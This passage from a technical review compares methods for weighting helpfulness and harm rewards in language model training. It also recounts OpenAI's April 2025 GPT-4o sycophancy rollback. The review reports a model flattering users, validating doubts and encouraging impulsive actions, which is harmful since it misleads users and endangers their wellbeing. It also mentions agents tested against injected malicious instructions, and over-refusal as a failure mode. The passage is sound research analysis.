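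| GDPO | The same, plus the size of advantages across a batch | Trivial differences count in full | Tool use, mathematics, code |
| SAW | The rule that weight follows relative spread | Rare violations lose influence, and the zero point matters | Tool use, summaries |
| CorrGRPO | The stated weights and the ranking of responses | Rewards with a wide spread dominate | Code, tool use, agents under attack |

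CorrGRPO's experiments with agents come closest to testing both helpfulness and safety. An agent had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. It earned one point for completing the task and one for resisting the attack. Overcaution is a risk because an agent that does nothing resists every attack.

On Agent Security Bench, a test the agents hadn't trained on, GRPO reduced the share of ordinary tasks that a Qwen2.5 7B agent completed from 65% to 30%. With CorrGRPO the share was 60%. On another unseen test, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the CorrGRPO agent and 14% against the GRPO agent. CorrGRPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller for Qwen3 8B, and the two methods were about equal for that model on the test split of the training environment. Hu and colleagues didn't include GDPO in these experiments. The experiments also tested resistance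 to outside attackers, which is different from deciding how much to tell a user who asks something risky.

*GD²PO* (2026), a later variant of GDPO, provides a more direct test. It trains on one reward for usefulness and one for harmlessness, then evaluates both on prompts from HH-RLHF, the Peking group's safety data and Alpaca. Its best version had the highest overall average on both base models. Usefulness and harmlessness scores tended to rise together.

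None of these methods checks whether a score is accurate. Ichihara and colleagues point out that giving rewards equal influence can be a mistake when one reward model is less reliable than another, or when one goal matters more, as safety matters more than style. For example, if the harm labels are noisier than the helpfulness labels, normalising each reward separately restores the spread that noise removed from the harm scores, but also enlarges their remaining errors.

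### Trusting each reward only up to a point

An earlier approach did account for when scores stop being accurate. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, October 2023) proposed raising each reward only to its *proxy point*, the level beyond which a higher score goes with lower true quality.

Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of several other measures of text quality in place of human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell.

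The two proxy points aren't independent, because raising one reward usually changes the other. The team fitted a surface to the results to estimate quality for each combination of the two scores. The best combination differed from the proxy points found by training on each reward alone, and targeting that combination gave better results. A developer who measures the reliable ranges of a helpfulness score and a harm score separately could therefore get both limits wrong for joint training.

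The most successful version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its proxy point. It uses Lagrange multipliers, like the adaptive λ in Safe RLHF, but these can become negative, which pushes a score back down after it overshoots. This version gave better quality than the best fixed weights found in ten trial runs. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long, because the fixed weights suited only the training length the team had chosen them for. Setting the proxy points 10% too high or too low reduced quality.

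This method might have suited Anthropic's 2022 assistant, because it could have held the over-optimised harmlessness score in place while the helpfulness score kept rising. But Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding proxy points requires some way to measure true quality during training. In their experiment a program could do this at any time, while a developer would need people to judge new responses repeatedly. They also tested only two rewards on one small model.

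### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

One release shows what can happen when a new reward changes the balance among existing ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

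OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the effect because people sometimes prefer agreeable responses.

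OpenAI didn't publish the weights, the spread of the scores or how it combined them, so we can't tell whether the new reward dominated in the way Ichihara and colleagues describe. The main reward could have lost influence even if its weight never changed. If it had been the only reward, adding an unrelated one with the same weight and spread would reduce its correlation with the total from 1 to 0.71. If the new reward had twice the spread, the correlation would be 0.45.

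Several kinds of test failed to stop the release:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
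- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the reward itself. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

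By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so no one can tell from it how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

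## Changing the balance after training

OpenAI had to restore an older version of GPT-4o to recover its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Operators, the companies that build services on a language model, may need a new balance for more ordinary reasons. A scene that suits a fiction site could break a medical service's rules, and rules change, for example when a country passes a new law on hate speech.

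An operator may want to change the rules about what counts as harmful, or only how much weight harm gets. Changing the rules normally requires new labels, a new cost model and another round of reinforcement learning. Changing only the weight still requires at least another round of reinforcement learning. Several methods from 2026 avoid part of this work.

### A reward model that reads the rules

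*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), which takes as input a conversation, the response to be judged and a list of harm categories, each with a written safety guideline. The guidelines for a game studio, for instance, allow graphic fights and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

CSRM is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model that predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". Its score, from 0 to 1, comes from the probabilities of those words. The team wanted this score to be *calibrated*, so that about 80% of responses scoring 0.8 comply with the rules. Ordinary safety classifiers often give scores close to 0 or 1, which don't help reinforcement learning distinguish a slight violation from a severe one.

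The training data reuses real conversations and varies the rules in two ways:

- **Categories:** A reasoning model invents one category that the response would violate and one that it wouldn't. The team adds either or both to the rules and randomly removes some existing categories, so the same response can be unsafe under one set of rules and safe under another.
- **Strictness:** A language model divides a category such as violence into specific violations, ranks them by severity, and writes guidelines that forbid only the worst few or progressively more.

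The generated guidelines don't always work as intended, so the team tests each pair with a classifier. They keep a pair only if they can be 95% confident that the stricter guideline catches more than 95% of the responses that the looser one flags. For example, the stricter guideline must catch every response if the looser one flags 59, but can miss up to four if it flags 200. Two authors checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 85% were in the intended order.

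CSRM then learns to score the same response higher under the looser guideline. If $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the response is safe, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(s_{\text{loose}}-s_{\text{strict}})$$

The published formula has the two terms the other way round. This is probably a misprint, since the trained model gives higher scores under more permissive rules.

On CoSApien, a benchmark with unfamiliar safety rules, CSRM had an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the best of seven other models. F1 penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Without the invented categories, CSRM scored 0.82. The test has 200 prompts, which is small, but the improvement is large.

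In another test, CSRM with standard rules flagged 84% of responses that violated a certain category. Deleting that category from the rules lowered the figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 71 points. CSRM seems to retain some general standard of harm from training, so an operator who wants to allow something has to permit it explicitly. Contradictory rules are risky. When the rules both forbade and allowed violence, CSRM flagged 32% of the violent responses, compared with 95% when the rules only forbade it.

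#### What CSRM changed in reinforcement learning

Jiang and colleagues used CSRM to train Mistral-7B, an older model with little safety training, for five kinds of operator. The reward was the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, as in OpenAI's safe-completions. For comparison, they trained other copies using safety scores from Llama Guard 3 or the original Llama 3.1. Each cell below shows safety (out of 1) and helpfulness (out of 5) after online reinforcement learning.

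| Rules written for | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.62 / 4.46 | 0.92 / 3.80 | 0.77 / 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.78 / 4.28 | 0.87 / 3.49 | 0.81 / 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.87 / 3.59 | 0.80 / 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.93 / 3.04 | 0.83 / 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.84 / 4.53 | 0.94 / 4.12 | 0.85 / 4.89 |

CSRM did better than Llama Guard on both helpfulness and safety under all five sets of rules. Compared with Llama 3.1, it made the policy more helpful but less safe every time. The team prefers CSRM because it has the highest combined score. That score is the product of helpfulness and safety, so it counts a violation as no worse than a useless answer. A fiction site might accept that, but a medical service probably wouldn't.

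The loss of safety may come partly from the training algorithm. When the researchers instead trained on ranked responses generated in advance, CSRM's safety scores were at most 0.005 below Llama 3.1's, and helpfulness was higher in four of the five cases. Online training gives policies more opportunity to learn to exploit CSRM's errors, but the researchers didn't study whether they do.

An operator can change CSRM's rules without relabelling data, retraining CSRM or building a new reward model, but a policy already in use won't change until the operator retrains it. The Mistral model needed a separate training run for each set of rules, with about 1,000 prompts per run.

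### Choosing among a frozen model's responses

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the policy unchanged and applies the new balance when someone uses it. Its method, LARA, gives each response the score

$$r_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness reward and $c$ the cost. In the most successful version, the model writes 20 complete responses and the user gets the one with the highest score.

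LARA borrows the limit on average cost from Safe RLHF, but sets λ before use and then keeps it fixed:

1. The frozen model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The reward and cost models score all 40,000.
2. For a trial value of λ, each response gets a weight proportional to $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. The weighted average cost estimates how harmful the chosen responses would be.
3. This average can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit.
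4. The team repeats the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and uses the 97.5th percentile of the results, to be cautious.

The resampling takes about two minutes. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
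| −5 | No solution | – |

LARA met every achievable limit, as measured by its own cost model. But λ rises steeply as the limit nears −4.5, and LARA cannot meet a limit of −5, because it can only choose among responses that the frozen model writes. If all 20 responses to a dangerous question are harmful, no value of λ can make LARA choose a safe one. The limits also have no absolute meaning, because the team trained the cost models only on comparisons. For example, they used a limit of −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen.

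LARA takes little compute to adjust to a new limit, but a lot to answer each question. It generates 20 responses and scores each with two models, whereas a policy trained with Safe RLHF generates one response. The extra compute may be worthwhile for an operator with few users or frequent changes to the limit, but with enough traffic, retraining takes less compute overall.

The team also tried three methods that use the score to adjust the probability of each next token as the model writes. In these methods, λ is only a rule of thumb because they have to score unfinished text. In the main evaluation, all three produced less helpful responses than the starting model.

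#### Two judges, two results

The main evaluation used the Peking group's Beaver reward and cost models on 1,024 test prompts. With λ at 0.6, choosing among 20 responses gave the best balance of any method that didn't retrain the policy. It was about as harmless as SafeDPO, a simpler relative of Safe RLHF, and more helpful, but Safe RLHF did better than both.

GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods in roughly the same order, but changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2 hardly affected its ratings of the chosen responses. The team argues that GPT-4o-mini treats helpfulness and harmlessness as one overall quality, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. They recommend relying on the Beaver models.

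That explanation isn't fully convincing. Harmlessness as judged by GPT-4o-mini did improve with λ for the token-by-token methods, so GPT-4o-mini can detect such a change. The Beaver models and LARA's own models also learned from closely related data, so they may share errors. λ clearly controls the learned cost, but the evidence that it controls harm is weaker.

### Models that take the weights as input

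A cheaper option at the time of use is to train one policy to follow many weightings. Lee and colleagues do this by writing percentages into the prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, place numerical weights before the prompt and train a Llama-2 model on 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Their method, MOC, combines two objectives:

- Raise the weighted sum of the rewards.
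- Keep the average rewards close to the weights themselves. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, training penalises average rewards that are far from 0.8 and 0.2.

MOC adjusts the emphasis on these objectives during training, using a shortcut that requires about as much computation as ordinary RLHF. The team could train a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. After training, an operator changes the balance by changing the numbers, and the model needs to generate only one response per question. However, because the second objective compares rewards directly with weights, the meaning of "0.8" depends on the scale and zero point of each reward model.

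#### Measuring a whole range of settings

A method with adjustable weights produces a set of outcomes, which researchers often summarise by its *hypervolume*. With two goals, this is the area covered by the rectangles that each have an outcome and a chosen reference point at opposite corners.

Suppose three settings have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), where higher is better. The rectangles that stretch from the reference point (0, 0) to each pair of scores together cover an area of 11. Without the middle setting, they cover 7. A fourth setting at (2, 2) would add no area, because (3, 3) is better on both goals.

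The percentages depend on the reference point. Moving it to (−10, −10) makes the area 191 with the middle setting and 187 without it, so the setting still adds 4, but this is now an increase of 2% instead of 57%. Hypervolumes from studies with different scales or reference points are therefore not comparable.

For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC had a hypervolume of 10.22, compared with 9.26 for the next best method, which also trains one model for all weights. MOC's average scores followed the order of the weights perfectly. A baseline that trains a separate policy for each weighting scored 9.05, but the team ran it at only five weightings, which can lower the hypervolume by leaving gaps in the area covered.

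MOC also worked with weights it hadn't trained on. This shows that it can interpolate between settings it had trained on, but not that it can handle new kinds of prompts. The main results rely entirely on reward model scores, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

Average scores can also hide weak control over individual responses. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method of this kind gave widely varying rewards under the same weights, and that the ranges for different weights overlapped substantially. An operator who shifted the weights towards safety might therefore get safer responses on average, but many could still have come from the old weights. To address this, they train the policy to make each response less likely under other weights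 than under the ones that produced it.

### Combining rewards token by token

Another group of methods keeps the main model frozen and uses smaller trained models to steer each token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, compare their method, CAGE, with three others:

- **MOD** fine-tunes one model for each goal and adds their next-token scores, multiplied by the chosen weights.
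- **GenARM** trains a token-level reward model for each goal and adds their weighted scores to those of the frozen model.
- **PARM** trains a single token-level reward model that takes the weights as input.

CAGE reuses GenARM's reward models but combines their scores through a game, in which each goal is a player. For each of the 50 most likely next tokens, a player offers an incentive between zero and that token's reward times the goal's weight. The model then picks tokens with probability

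$$\pi(\text{token})\;\propto\;\pi_0(\text{token})\,e^{Y/\tau}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen model's probability, $Y$ is the sum of the incentives, and $\tau$ controls how closely the result follows the frozen model. A player gains when the model favours tokens with a high reward for its goal, but pays for the incentives on the tokens chosen. If every player offered the maximum, the result would be an ordinary weighted sum. Since incentives are costly, players usually do better by offering less, and the program adjusts the offers until they settle.

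The table shows the safety results on 1,000 test prompts. The main models are Alpaca-7B and the larger Alpaca-65B, both steered by 7B models.

| Method | Hypervolume, Alpaca-7B | Hypervolume, Alpaca-65B | Seconds per prompt, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114 | – | – |
| GenARM | 111 | 262 | 22 |
| PARM | 103 | 222 | 14 |
| CAGE | 261 | 356 | 67 |

CAGE's hypervolume on Alpaca-7B is 129% higher than that of the best alternative, although the paper claims an increase of more than 200%. The method is also slow, taking over a minute per prompt on one A100 graphics card.

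Alpaca-7B gives many harmful responses without steering, so it has plenty of room to improve. Llama-2-7B-Chat already has safety training. On that model, with humour as a third goal, CAGE's hypervolume was 7.26 and GenARM's was 7.17. CAGE did worse than GenARM when the weights covered only harmlessness and humour.

Chen and colleagues also prove that small errors in the rewards cause only proportionally small changes in the steered model. But the theorem requires a very large τ. With 50 tokens and two goals, τ must be at least about two million times a bound on how far each player's incentives fall short of their maximum. The experiments used a τ of 0.1, so the guarantee almost certainly doesn't cover them. Even where it applies, it doesn't cover a reward model that badly misjudges a response.

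### Retraining without a reward model

If an operator has to retrain the policy, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* describes how to do so without reward or cost models. Its method, RACO, trains directly on preference pairs with a separate label for each goal. Each goal's labels give a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model to fit those labels better. The gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict.

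RACO starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction of limited size that favours whichever goal would otherwise improve least. In an earlier version of this idea, the correction could work against the operator's choice of weights. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, for example, the correction might be 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. RACO caps each share at that goal's weight, so harmlessness falls from 0.7 to 0.2 while helpfulness stays at 0.3. After rescaling, the correction is 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness.

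RACO provably ends at a point where small changes no longer improve the weighted loss. Ordinary weighted training is also designed to reach such a point, so any advantage RACO has must come from the path it takes during training or from which of these points it reaches.

On small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, RACO had a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than two other reward-free methods when scored by the BeaverTails dataset's judge models. The results were less consistent when GPT-5.1 judged the responses under instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. At lower helpfulness weights, its win rate sometimes fell below 50%, to as low as 43%.

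RACO fixes the weights during training, so changing the balance requires another training run. Removing the reward model doesn't eliminate label noise, because wrong labels then change the policy directly.

### What a setting means when the judge is wrong

| Method | What an operator can change without retraining the policy | Judge of the final responses | New prompts | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
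| CSRM | Nothing, although the reward model accepts new rules | CoSApien's safety and helpfulness scores | Unfamiliar rules, but training prompts written to resemble the test | Not tested |
| LARA | The cost limit | Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini | Held-out prompts from the same dataset | Not tested |
| MOC | The weights | Reward models | New weights only | Not tested |
| CAGE | The weights | The Beaver models that also supplied its rewards | Held-out prompts from the same dataset | Theorem only |
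| RACO | Nothing | BeaverTails judges and GPT-5.1 | Held-out prompts from the same dataset | Not tested |

None of these comparisons used human ratings of the final responses, and only LARA and RACO added a general-purpose language model as a second judge. LARA's cautious choice of λ allows for chance variation among its 2,000 prompts, but resampling those prompts can't show how the choice will perform on other kinds of prompts.

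Errors that the judge shares with the training reward can greatly inflate a hypervolume. Suppose the policy in the earlier example learns a stock phrase that adds one point to both scores at every setting. The outcomes become (5, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 5), and the hypervolume rises from 11 to 20, even though no answer has improved.

A wrong score can also leave an operator without the setting they want. In the Safe RLHF example, raising λ couldn't make up for an underrated cost, and the same is true when LARA chooses among those three replies.

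| Reply | Reward | True cost | Score with the true cost | Score if the full answer's cost is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 1 | 2 − λ | 2 + λ |
| Partial answer | 1 | −1 | 1 + λ | 1 + λ |
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | −1 + 2λ | −1 + 2λ |

With the true costs, LARA picks the full answer when λ is below 0.5, the partial answer between 0.5 and 2, and the refusal above 2. With the wrong cost, it switches from the full answer to the refusal at 3 and never picks the partial answer. A medical service that raised λ from 1 to 2.5 would then see no change in its answer to this question, and at 3.5 it would start refusing. To discover this, the service would need people to read its model's responses to its users' questions at several settings of λ.
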